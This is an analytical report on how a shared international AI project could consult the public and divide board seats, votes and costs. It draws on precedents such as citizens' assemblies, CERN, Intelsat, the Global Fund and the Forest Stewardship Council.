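The founders of a joint project usually settle its goal first, often before they announce anything, then its membership, its site and finally the treaty text. People who object to the goal therefore have little to gain from commenting on the treaty.

Geneva held its referendum on CERN after planners had chosen the site but before digging began, so a defeat would still have forced them to move. Colombia, by contrast, left too little time after the consultation on its national AI roadmap to reopen and settle a serious question, even if officials read every comment. The government published the final version on 12 February 2024, six days after comments closed, and said that citizens' feedback had "improved" it. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which checked whether governments used the comments they asked for, found that the final text kept the draft's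 structure and content and did not point out any changes.

Organisers can test a consultation by listing, on the day it opens, the decisions not yet made and the date each will be made. If no decisions remain, the consultation is a publicity campaign and would be better described as one.

### Comparing the methods

Cost figures for these methods are patchy. The figures below for juries and assemblies are from *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 OECD report in which Česnulaitytė averaged the costs of the 72 processes for which she had data. The other entries are rough estimates.

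| Method | Cost | Time | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open written call | Low to run, higher to read properly | One to three months | Anyone who hears about it, mostly organised groups | Objections, evidence, suggested wording |
| Expert hearings | Travel and staff | Days or weeks | People the organisers invite | Technical corrections |
| Survey | Tens of thousands of euros per country | Weeks | A sample of the population | Percentages, on questions the organisers wrote |
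| Citizens' jury | About €67,000 | About four days of meetings | About 34 people chosen by lot | Recommendations on one question |
| Citizens' assembly | About €1.8 million | Several meetings over some months | Often about 100 people chosen by lot | Detailed recommendations, with votes |
| Standing advisory panel | Staff and meetings every year | Permanent | Appointed members | Continuing advice, and a memory of earlier promises |

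The average cost of an assembly is based on very few cases, since the OECD had counted only six assemblies by late 2019, compared with 115 juries. Even so, cost should rarely be the deciding factor. An assembly at that price would use less than 0.2% of the European initiative's first-phase resources, and a far smaller share of the budget of any project able to train a frontier model.

The main constraint on holding an assembly is time. Organisers have to agree on the question, recruit members, find speakers both sides trust, and leave weeks between meetings for people to think. That is hard to fit between two ministerial summits. A call for written submissions or a survey fits easily, which is probably why governments so often choose them.

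The methods also serve different purposes. An open call is good for finding the one person who has spotted a flaw, but bad for measuring how many people share a view. A survey is better for measuring opinion, though it is unlikely to find that person. If it finds that 60% of people want international control of AI, many of them will have first thought about it when the interviewer asked. An assembly shows what people conclude after hearing the arguments, which is closer to what a parliament needs to know. But a hundred people are too few for reliable percentages, since even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

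It therefore makes sense to combine these methods. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an exercise from November 2025 that began with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, followed by an assembly of 40 people who drew up 20 proposals. The OECD warns that organisers who combine methods must explain beforehand how the results of one stage feed into the next. For a shared AI project, a written call could collect objections, an assembly could weigh the main ones, and a survey could test whether people outside the assembly agree with its conclusions.

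Standing panels are useful later on because a founding consultation can only cover problems that somebody foresees. A laboratory will face decisions about releasing models or taking military work that nobody has anticipated. Panel members who serve for years come to know the staff and may start to share their views, so fixed terms help. Some outside groups will want a voting board seat instead of an advisory role.

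### Who gets a seat in a world assembly

Even a seemingly neutral method like choosing people by lot requires the organisers to decide first which population to draw from. For a project that affects everybody, the obvious choice is the whole world.

India has about 1.46 billion people and China about 1.42 billion, out of roughly 8.2 billion worldwide. If a 100-seat assembly is divided by population, India gets about 18 seats and China 17, for a total of 35. The European Union, with 450 million people, gets five or six, and the United States about four. Norway, with 5.6 million people, gets 0.07 of a seat. If members were chosen purely by lottery, about 93% of assemblies would have no Norwegian member.

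A purely random draw is fair by the usual democratic standard, because each seat stands for about 82 million people and everyone has the same chance of being picked. It may still be useless to the organisers, since it would typically reach only about 40 countries and leave some 150 without anybody. If Norway is paying for the project and is one of those left out, its parliament will ask why no Norwegian was included.

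Quotas can change this, but every kind makes representation less equal. The last column below shows how much more one Norwegian counts than one Indian when seats are allocated.

| Rule for 100 seats | India and China | European Union | Norway | One Norwegian counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | 35 | 5–6 | Usually none | 1 Indian |
| At most ten seats each for India and China | 20 | 6–7 | Usually none | 2 Indians |
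| Twenty seats for each of the UN's five regional groups | 12 | 13 | Usually none | 5 Indians |
| Population, plus one guaranteed seat for Norway | 35 | 5–6 | 1 | 15 Indians |

Diplomats would choose the regional rule first, and it looks balanced, but it more than doubles the EU's seats, partly because EU members belong to more than one regional group. It still usually leaves Norway out. Asia fares worst under it. The Asia-Pacific group has about 4.7 billion people and the Eastern European group about 330 million, so each Asia-Pacific seat represents 14 times as many people as each Eastern European seat.

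A guaranteed seat solves Norway's problem and only slightly reduces everyone else's share of seats, as long as only a few countries ask for one. If all 193 UN members did, there would not be enough seats. An assembly of 300 could give each country one seat and share out the other 107 by population. India would then have 20 seats, or 7% of the total, although it has 18% of the world's people.

The right population to draw an assembly from depends on what the project is for. A middle-power laboratory spends its members' taxes and serves their citizens, so it can reasonably draw an assembly from its member countries alone, with a minimum number of participants from each. An inspectorate would make rules that affect people everywhere, so underrepresenting Indians and Chinese would be much harder to defend. Organisers could also split the work between a world assembly, which would consider what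 the body should never do, and national juries, which would consider what their own country should pay and receive. Twelve juries at €67,000 each would cost about €800,000, less than half the cost of one average assembly.

Sampling is also difficult because most people decline the invitation. For the Swiss assembly, the statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected names, according to the EPFL AI Center, and 40 people took part. People who accept such invitations tend to be more interested in politics and more confident in meetings than those who don't. Organisers partly correct for this by filling quotas for age, sex, region and education from among the volunteers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on the use of personal data, reports that at least 40 citizens' assemblies have used one algorithm designed to do this fairly. The quotas cannot correct for enthusiasm,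 so an assembly on AI will probably include too few of the voters and taxpayers who find the subject boring.

### A global assembly in practice

A world assembly is feasible, as the Global Citizens' Assembly on food systems and climate showed when 105 people from more than 60 countries took part, all by video call. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains that local partner organisations helped to find potential participants, and the organisers selected the members from among them in early January 2026. The members met for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March, in working groups arranged by time zone, and the local partners supported them throughout.

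*How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) describes a citizens' assembly that its author, Rich Wilson, helped to organise through the Iswe Foundation. Wilson says the selection mirrored the world's population, with a slight tilt towards the Global South and places more exposed to climate change. The members came from about 50% more countries than a simple lottery would probably have produced, so the organisers must have spread the seats quite widely.

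The members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. One would tie three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practice instead of output. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the meetings, including among members from livestock-farming communities. Wilson takes this as proof that people can handle hard trade-offs given time and evidence. The rise is impressive, but it also shows how much the results depend on who chooses the evidence. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI systems could cause a catastrophe, so in similar meetings on AI each side would object to the other's speakers, and organisers would need a published rule for choosing them.

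The members also agreed more easily than governments would, since they did not have to pay for anything they recommended. An assembly on a shared AI project would give more useful answers if it had to work within a budget, for example by choosing between a safety laboratory, a general model and cheaper access to existing models.

The assembly's recommendations are meant to feed into the UN climate talks. A coalition that includes Brazil has endorsed the process, but no government had to reply. Wilson says it is up to governments whether they listen. He calls this the first global assembly of its kind, though another, with 100 members, met before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow.

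At the Paris summit in February 2025, a coalition backed by France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom announced a comparable plan for AI, a series of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls for over 10,000 people in more than 100 countries. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* reports that the first experiment involved 70 students.

### When outsiders write the text

Two older processes went beyond consultation and let people outside government draft the result. The World Commission on Dams began work in 1998, when opposition to large dams had stalled projects in several countries and damaged the World Bank, which had funded many of them. The Bank and the conservation union IUCN set up the commission, which had twelve members. They included Medha Patkar, who led the protests against India's Narmada dams, and Göran Lindahl, chief executive of the engineering company ABB,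 which sold equipment for dams. The commission received 947 submissions from 79 countries, and about 1,400 people took part in its four regional consultations. A forum of 68 organisations gave it feedback.

Patkar and Lindahl both signed the final report in November 2000, even though the members had started far apart. The report contained 26 guidelines, and its central idea was that people whose land a dam would flood should negotiate as holders of rights.

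The governments that built most of the dams had never agreed to be bound by the World Commission on Dams' guidelines. India had refused to host the commission's South Asian consultation, which moved to Sri Lanka. India and China rejected the guidelines, and the World Bank said it would use them as a reference but not adopt them. The guidelines still had some effect through a 2004 EU law on carbon credits, which required member states to ensure that large hydropower projects respected the commission's criteria. This gave developers a financial reason to consider them.

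The commission is probably the closest precedent for a public inquiry into frontier AI. It shows that bitter opponents can agree on a text if they have two and a half years, independent staff and their own evidence. It also shows that agreement among stakeholders does not mean that governments that took no part will agree too. A shared AI project would need the finance and technology ministries of its likely members to take part, or at least promise to reply.

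NETmundial, a meeting on internet governance held in São Paulo in April 2014, included governments from the start. Brazil called the meeting after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Organisers collected 188 written contributions from 46 countries, turned them into a draft and received about 1,370 online comments on it. Around 1,480 people from 97 countries attended. In the open sessions, speakers queued at four microphones, one each for governments, companies, civil society, and academics and engineers. The chairs called on each microphone in turn, so ministers had no priority over activists.

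The meeting produced a statement of principles in two days, which UN negotiations seldom manage. Participants reached agreement by leaving out what they couldn't agree on. Net neutrality, the rule that networks must treat all traffic alike, became a topic for further discussion, and many civil society groups thought the language on surveillance was weak. The statement was not binding, and Russia, Cuba and India did not endorse it at the meeting. A follow-up body faded within a few years.

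The microphones are worth copying at a founding conference for an AI project. The two-day deadline is less worth copying, at least for questions about money and control, because participants will drop those questions to finish on time.

### The consultations on AI

The UN's advisory body on AI, 39 experts whom the Secretary-General appointed in 2023, published an interim report that December. The report described the functions that global governance should perform but left open which institutions would carry them out. The advisory body then heard from more than 2,000 people, held 18 discussions with over 500 experts, and received more than 250 written submissions before publishing seven recommendations in its second report in September 2024. The timing was sensible because people could comment on the aims before anyone had designed the institutions.

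Governments acted on two of these recommendations within a year. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisory body had proposed, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes. These were among the cheapest recommendations and took no power away from any government. The published record doesn't show how far the consultations shaped these two proposals, because the body summarised what it heard without tracing each recommendation back to the comments.

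France consulted a larger and less expert public before the Paris summit. Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, the online platform Make.org asked people how AI could serve the public good. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant. At most one participant in twenty proposed an idea, and the rest voted for, against or neutral on other people's ideas. An idea counted as popular if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if support was lower and more than 15% of votes were against.

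Participants liked the idea of a world or European ethics body and of regular reports on AI like those of the UN climate panel. They also wanted to keep AI under human control and to see it used in medical diagnosis. They disagreed about using AI in schools, using it to guide public policy, and banning it outright. None of the 24 headline ideas concerned a jointly owned laboratory or model. The question was so broad that a government could find support in the answers for almost anything it was already doing.

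More than 200 experts and civil society groups took part in a parallel consultation. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists five shared priorities: global governance that includes civil society and the Global South, common safety standards, AI education, environmental limits, and AI for public-interest problems. The organisers presented the results on 9 December 2024, nine weeks before the summit. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy, thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit". She did not say which recommendations France would take up.

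Some of the summit's results did match the consultation's findings. It launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, and a coalition on AI's environmental footprint. But France had chosen public-interest AI as a summit theme before the consultation finished, so the match is weak evidence that the consultation influenced the results. Before the summit, more than 40 civil society groups complained in a letter, reproduced in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, that they are usually heard only after decisions have been made. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, written from Paraguay, reports that critics made the same point about the summit's declaration, whose drafters did not consult civil society or academics beforehand. Participants in the two consultations therefore influenced the agenda at most, while diplomats negotiated the text separately.

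### The UN Global Dialogue of 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The higher number may include people who registered but did not attend.

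From January, the meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held regional, thematic and online consultations and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Organisers of a shared project should expect the same split. A laboratory that promises computing time and training will appeal to ministers from poorer countries, but other groups it consults will ask how it will prevent harm.

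Official statements confirm part of this. The legal scholars found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the G77 and China, which represents most developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. The scholars concluded that the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one theme, access to AI and the ability to govern it.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. This is unusual, because open calls usually attract well-funded groups in rich capitals. Regional meetings probably helped. Researchers at the NYU Center on International Cooperation had recommended them in January, along with explicit targets for balance among participants. Aneja and Gupta also credit the co-chairs with asking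 people how the Dialogue itself should work, which many organisers decide before inviting anyone.

The event was less open than the preparation for it. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice and that outside groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked for modest, practical changes to the second Dialogue, such as help with visas and two weeks' notice of any change to a panel. Delegations from most of the world attended, but the United States, the country with the most computing power, did not.

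The co-chairs produced a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are the promise of AI for development, the gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Hardly any government would object to these, so they offer limited guidance. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into commitments, and that it remains unclear how the written suggestions will be used. The new co-chairs could explain what they did with the first batch of suggestions at the next session, which the UN's calendar lists for 3–4 May 2027 in New York.

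### How often authorities act on what they hear

The best-known figures come from the OECD report that contains Česnulaitytė's chapter. The report has follow-up data for 55 processes in which a public authority received recommendations from a group chosen by lot. The authority carried out at least half of the recommendations in 42 of these processes (76%), including 20 in which it carried out all of them. In six, it carried out none.

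The figure overstates how often authorities act on recommendations, because those that ignored their citizens had little reason to keep records of it. The OECD had collected 282 processes in its member countries. If authorities did nothing in the 227 cases without such records, the share that acted on half or more of the recommendations would be only 15%. The true share must lie between the two figures, but nobody knows where. About half of the processes were also local and dealt with matters such as town planning, where a council can decide alone. Only 3% were international, and recommendations can stall at many more points in a project that needs a dozen governments to agree.

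Authorities may also adopt only the recommendations that suit them. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking Participation*, followed 571 proposals from 39 local participation exercises in Spain. Proposals were more likely to survive if they were cheap, required little change to existing policy and had support within the local government. The design of the process also affected the outcome, so officials' existing plans were not the only factor. Even with a high implementation rate, authorities may have dropped the few proposals that would have changed policy significantly.

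National cases show that the influence of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on what happens after it votes. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended that the constitution's near-total ban on abortion should not stand in full, which gave politicians good evidence that the public was more open to change than they were. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that parliament had to listen and respond but did not have to agree. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters repealed the ban.

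President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of France's citizens' climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", either to parliament or a referendum or directly into regulation. He then rejected three of the 149, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. Several became law, but when the members graded the government's response in 2021, they gave it 3.3 out of 10. They would probably have been happier with a more modest promise that the government kept.

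South Australia offers a useful case for organisers of an expensive project. Its premier, Jay Weatherill, used citizens' juries regularly. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* reports that the state made some of their recommendations law and that jurors came to trust the government more. In 2016 his government wanted to explore storing other countries' nuclear waste, which could have earned the state billions, and put the question to a jury of about 350 people. Two-thirds opposed the plan under any circumstances. Many jurors did not trust the economic forecasts or the government's ability to run such a site. The opposition party opposed the plan within days, and Weatherill later dropped it.

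The outcome was a disaster for the government, but it had spent little compared with the cost of building a waste store that the next government might cancel. Jurors also objected that Aboriginal landowners had not consented, which a promoter could have found out at the start. An AI project faces similar questions of trust, and its promoters should hear the public's answers before they order the chips.

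### Is consultation only decoration?

Critics say that organisers choose the question, the experts and the timing, and remain free to ignore the answer. The organisers still get publicity photographs and can claim in the preamble that the dialogue was inclusive. Critics add that consultation can do harm by taking up the time of small organisations that might otherwise have campaigned, and by letting officials say that everyone had a chance to speak.

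The evidence supports much of this. Colombia's six days and the envoy's thanks in Paris fit the description, and *Lost in Translation* adds an American example, a government report on open AI models that mentioned a call for comments without showing how they had influenced it. Ireland and South Australia don't fit. Politicians there put a question to citizens without controlling the answer, and the answer changed policy. Ireland made a change that its governments had avoided for decades, and South Australia moved away from its government's own plan. In both cases the question was specific and was tied to a pending public decision, so ignoring the answer would have been embarrassing.

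A duty to publish a reasoned response is meant to create that embarrassment. The authority must list each recommendation, say whether it accepts it, and give reasons for any it rejects. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes this practice, in which governments may also publish a timetable for the recommendations they accept. Australia did part of this after a 2023 consultation on AI. Its interim report set out what people had said and answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous member of the public.

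Officials can keep their response to a consultation short by answering the arguments rather than each submission. Reading 1,500 submissions at an hour each would take one person about nine months, but most of them repeat a few dozen arguments.

The duty to reply has limits, as the European Union's experience shows. If a million citizens sign a valid European Citizens' Initiative, the European Commission must give a reasoned reply within six months. In 2021 it answered an initiative against caged farming by promising to propose a law by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. Even a thorough reply can have no effect if nobody checks whether officials follow through. The duty may also lead officials to ask narrower questions, since they will have to answer the responses.

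A joint project has the added difficulty that several governments share the decision, and each can blame the others for rejecting a recommendation. Founders could get round this with an interim stage like the one CERN used. They could use the interim agreement to require the council to answer an assembly's recommendations within, say, three months and before anyone signs the treaty. Each government would then have to send the answer to its parliament along with the treaty. Members of parliament who object to a rejection could withhold ratification, a stronger sanction than any advisory panel has.

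The council will keep some of its reasons secret. It may refuse to publish a site's security plan or a company's prices, citing security or commercial confidentiality without giving details. If it does this for half the list, the outside groups will doubt its reasons, and some will leave. The council could reduce that risk by letting a few members of the assembly read the confidential reasons and report whether they found them convincing.

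## Dividing the seats, votes and costs

Backers who agree that a shared AI project should exist must still decide who sits on the board, how votes pass, who pays, who gets the results, and how members join and leave. Each decision limits the ones that follow. For example, a board made up only of governments can weight votes by financial contribution, but that rule would leave universities or patients' groups with no say if they also had seats.

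CERN, the satellite network Intelsat, the Global Fund and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, have divided seats, votes and costs in quite different ways. None of them had to guard anything like the weights of a frontier model, so an AI project can copy their voting rules more easily than their rules for sharing results.

### CERN: equal votes, with a check for the big payers

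Every member state has one vote in CERN's council, however much it pays. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), two-thirds of the states voting must approve the budget, two-thirds of all members must approve a new programme, and every member must agree before a new state can join.

Each CERN member state's contribution depends on its average national income over three years, and the council can cap any one country's share. For 2026, CERN lists Germany at 20.4% of members' contributions, Britain at 15.1%, France at 13.0% and Estonia at 0.17%. Germany and Estonia have equal votes, although Germany pays about 120 times as much.

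The big payers have more protection than this suggests. A finance committee of all the members advises the council, and CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022) requires two-thirds of the states voting to support a budget before the committee can recommend it. The states in favour must also pay at least 70% of the contributions of everyone present, so an abstention counts against the budget. If all 25 members attend, Germany can block the recommendation with just Britain, France or Italy, because each of those pairs pays more than 30%. Nine small members can also block it by denying it two-thirds of the votes, even though the nine smallest together pay less than 6%. The council could still adopt a budget that failed the financial test, since the convention requires only two-thirds of the states voting, but that budget would rely partly on contributions from the states that objected.

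CERN's members rarely need to argue about who owns the results, because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish what it finds. They do care about how supply contracts are shared. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* explains that the organisation divides each country's share of these contracts by its share of the budget, and classes the country as "poorly balanced" if the ratio is below one. CERN can therefore track fairness while buying centrally, without assigning parts of the machine to members in advance as ITER did.

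A state that joins late pays a special contribution towards equipment the other members have already bought, and the money reduces those members' bills. Members that fall more than two years behind on payments lose their vote, and two-thirds of all members can expel a state that breaks its obligations.

A state can leave CERN at the end of the year after the one in which it gives notice, unless it has promised to stay longer in a particular programme. The Centre for Future Generations cites CERN as a model of long-term funding because members commit for at least seven years, but CERN's convention barred withdrawal only during its first seven years, which ended in 1961. An AI laboratory that needs longer commitments would have to write them into its own agreement.

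### Intelsat: votes by use, and a promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's early history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States led in satellite technology and could have built the network alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and would need other countries to accept ground stations on their territory anyway.

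Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the network, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii or Puerto Rico added to the American total. The United States started with just over 60% of the votes, and a cap on the total share of later members kept it above half. Any formula for weighting votes will involve choices like the one to count long domestic calls. An AI project could weight votes by money contributed, computing time used or chips supplied, and each choice would favour a different member.

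The Americans could win an ordinary vote alone. For fourteen important kinds of decision, they also needed support from other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so a united Europe could block these decisions. For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch contract but not prevent it. The members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict the result of a vote.

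Members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid for the service they used. They also had free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies received contracts in proportion to investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

Europe accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreements were interim and required the United States to call a conference on permanent ones, where every member would have a say. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. Talks opened in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use. COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

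### The Global Fund: two groups that must both agree

The Global Fund gives votes to people who contribute no money and protects both them and the donors from being outvoted. Its bylaws, as amended in May 2022, divide the board's twenty voting seats into two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). One group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people living with the diseases. Most seats belong to a *constituency*, a group of similar members that shares a seat and chooses who fills it.

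The board tries for consensus, and if that fails, any voting member can call a vote. A motion then needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each group. If all ten members of each group are present, that means seven votes from each, so four members of either group can block a motion that the other sixteen support. Because the rule counts members present rather than votes cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

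The number of votes needed depends slightly on attendance. If nine members of a group attend, six votes are enough and it still takes four to block. If eight or fewer attend, three can block. The board cannot meet unless at least six members of each group are present.

The double majority makes it much harder for one side to win by persuading a few members of the other. If all twenty members voted in a single pool under a two-thirds rule, a motion would need fourteen votes, and the ten donor members could win with four votes from the other side. Under the actual rule they need seven.

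The bylaws also let the board act without a meeting, in which case motions pass by default. Normally, four members of one group can block a motion by objecting. Blocking a motion to refuse a funding commitment takes objections from four members of each group, so refusing money is easier than granting it.

New donors join the Global Fund's board in stages. Governments that have each pledged at least $10 million for the current funding period but are outside the voting constituencies share one non-voting seat. According to the fund's *Board Decisions*, the board asked for a process to move a new donor into a voting constituency once the donor had given more than a set amount for two consecutive periods.

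Some organisations have found voting in two groups too complicated. The founding document of GCERF, a Geneva fund that supports community work against violent extremism, proposed a similar division, with a majority needed in each group. In GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), the secretariat recommended a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity". The drawback is that a few members of one group can join all of the other group and outvote the rest of their own.

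### The same vote under three rules

A hypothetical AI laboratory has twenty board seats. Ten go to the governments that fund it, which pay 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1% of the cost. The other ten go to countries that will use the model but can't afford to contribute, and to researchers, companies and public-interest groups. The last column of the table gives the chance that a proposal passes if each member independently has an 80% chance of supporting it.

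| Rule | Needed to pass | Smallest group that can block | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 20 members | Any one member | About 1% |
| Global Fund rule | 7 votes in each group | 4 members of either group | 77% |
| Votes weighted by payment, two-thirds majority | Governments paying two-thirds of the cost | 2 governments, such as those paying 30% and 5% | 79% |

The figure for consensus is too pessimistic, because members seldom veto proposals they only mildly dislike, and governments influence one another. The other two rules give surprisingly similar results. In this example, giving half the board's seats to members that pay nothing barely slows its decisions.

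The choice of voting rule changes who wins. Under weighted voting, the four largest payers could sell the model to an arms company against the wishes of the other six governments, and the ten members who pay nothing would have no vote. Under the Global Fund's double majority rule, four of those ten could hold up an order for chips that every paying government wanted. A laboratory could reasonably use weighted votes for its budget and purchases, and the double majority for releasing a model or accepting military work.

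### The Forest Stewardship Council: equal chambers

Environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to set standards for well-managed forests and to license a label for their wood. Governments can't join. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the votes at the general assembly, however many members it has. Each chamber's votes are split evenly between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. If a chamber had 300 members from richer countries and 100 from poorer ones, one vote from a poorer country would count roughly as much as three from richer ones. At recent assemblies a motion has needed a majority in every chamber.

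The FSC's founders first gave business only a quarter of the votes and moved to equal thirds a few years later. Certified companies supply most of the FSC's income through fees, so business pays far more than a third of the cost.

Equal chambers haven't satisfied every group. European forest owners who thought the rules didn't suit small family forests started a rival label in 1999, and it now covers a larger area. Greenpeace International left in 2018 because it no longer trusted the original label to protect forests.

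Chambers would suit a body that writes AI standards better than a laboratory that spends public money, where governments would want votes of their own. They could also address Gomez's charge that the big American developers are forming a cartel, because if developers held a third of the votes in the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, they could block a rule they thought unworkable but could not write the rules alone. But unless the law obliges companies to follow a body's standards, those that lose a vote can set up another body that suits them better, as the rival timber label shows.

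### What is different about AI

CERN can give its members equal votes partly because it has few secrets to share. An AI laboratory's most valuable product is its model weights, and a member that copies them keeps them after it leaves. The founders need to decide early whether members will hold the weights or only use the model on the laboratory's machines. A sensible rule would let departing members keep using models finished while they were paying, but give them no later ones. Members with only remote access would be easier to cut off, so governments worried about relying on a foreign supplier may refuse to join on those terms.

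Late joiners raise a related problem. CERN's special contribution from new members works because tunnels and magnets last for decades, whereas the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of AI chips at four years. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the Centre's Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated that a European laboratory would need about €18 billion of chips and the equipment that connects them. If a country with a 5% share joined after two years, half of that value would remain, so it should arguably pay €450 million instead of €900 million. But the founders took the risk that the project would fail, so they might fairly ask for more.

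Security clearance can give members with equal votes unequal access to the information they need to vote. Juijn and colleagues propose two levels of security. Partner companies could join work at the lower level, while staff at the upper level would face integrity tests and monitoring for insider threats. Governments that wanted the sensitive results would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. A country that didn't meet them might still have a vote on releasing a model whose test results it couldn't read. The board could appoint a trusted group of cleared experts to advise such countries, or limit votes on secret matters to cleared members and announce that rule before anyone signs.

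National law can also override what members agree. Intelsat's members had a right to the organisation's technical data, but Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. An AI laboratory with American staff, chips or data centres would face the same limits, so sharing the weights with every member might be unlawful in the country where they are held, even if members voted for it.

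Licence terms determine who profits. Intelsat paid members a return on what they invested, an approach that rewards the rich countries that put in most. The Centre proposes terms that get stricter as models become more dangerous. The laboratory would publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted companies that help fund its work, and run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access to them.

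A decision to halt a training run differs from most board decisions because it may be too urgent to wait for the next meeting. The outcome can also depend on whether the board votes on continuing the run or on stopping it. Under the Global Fund's rule, four worried members of one group could stop a run that needed the board's approval at fixed checkpoints to continue. If the run continued until the board voted to stop it, those four could not stop it alone, and four members of one group who wanted it to continue could block a vote to stop it.

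The project can afford a short halt in training, because developers regularly save a model's progress and can resume from there. Juijn and colleagues' total budget of €31.5 billion over three years comes to about €29 million a day. If any member could order a three-day pause, which the board could then vote to extend, a false alarm would waste at most about €86 million. The number of pauses each member can order would need a limit, or a member could use them to win concessions on other issues.

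### The blueprint for a European CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations has the most complete design for a European laboratory. Each country would send one political representative to the board, and the other members would have to approve each nominee by a supermajority. The European Commission might also have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily management. Companies could advise but not vote.

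Votes would be "partly weighted" by what each country invests, and big decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Changes of strategy, including admitting new members, could need separate supermajorities of the full members and of the founders, so that latecomers could not change the project's purpose by outnumbering the founders.

Two boards of independent experts would report to the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic decisions, publish some of its findings and advise on which programmes to start. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to build or release larger models, and check that the laboratory followed its safety rules.

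The design has two classes of member. Full members would pay much more, vote, and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would use cloud products and join less sensitive research. The founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. An existing member would guide each applicant through the process, as in a digital trade agreement that Singapore belongs to. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access or expel it for actions such as passing technology to outsiders or deliberately obstructing the project.

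The Centre warns that governments may favour projects that help their own industries, and that a growing membership could paralyse the institution. To prevent this, it would limit politicians to strategy. That limit will be hard to enforce in AI, where choosing which model to train next is a technical decision, an industrial one and sometimes a military one. The board would also get only quarterly reports, and a large training run could start and finish between two of them.

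The blueprint also postpones the argument most likely to divide the founders. It does not set how much a government's funding would count toward its votes, and it leaves the exact supermajority for admitting members to later negotiation. If half the votes were shared equally and half in proportion to funding, a government paying 30% of the costs in a group of ten would have 20% of the votes. If all the votes were in proportion to funding, it would have 30% and would need only one medium-sized ally to block a two-thirds majority. CERN's rules offer little guidance on dividing large profits between members, since Chatham House points out that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science and it has never had such profits to divide.

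### An Intelsat for AI

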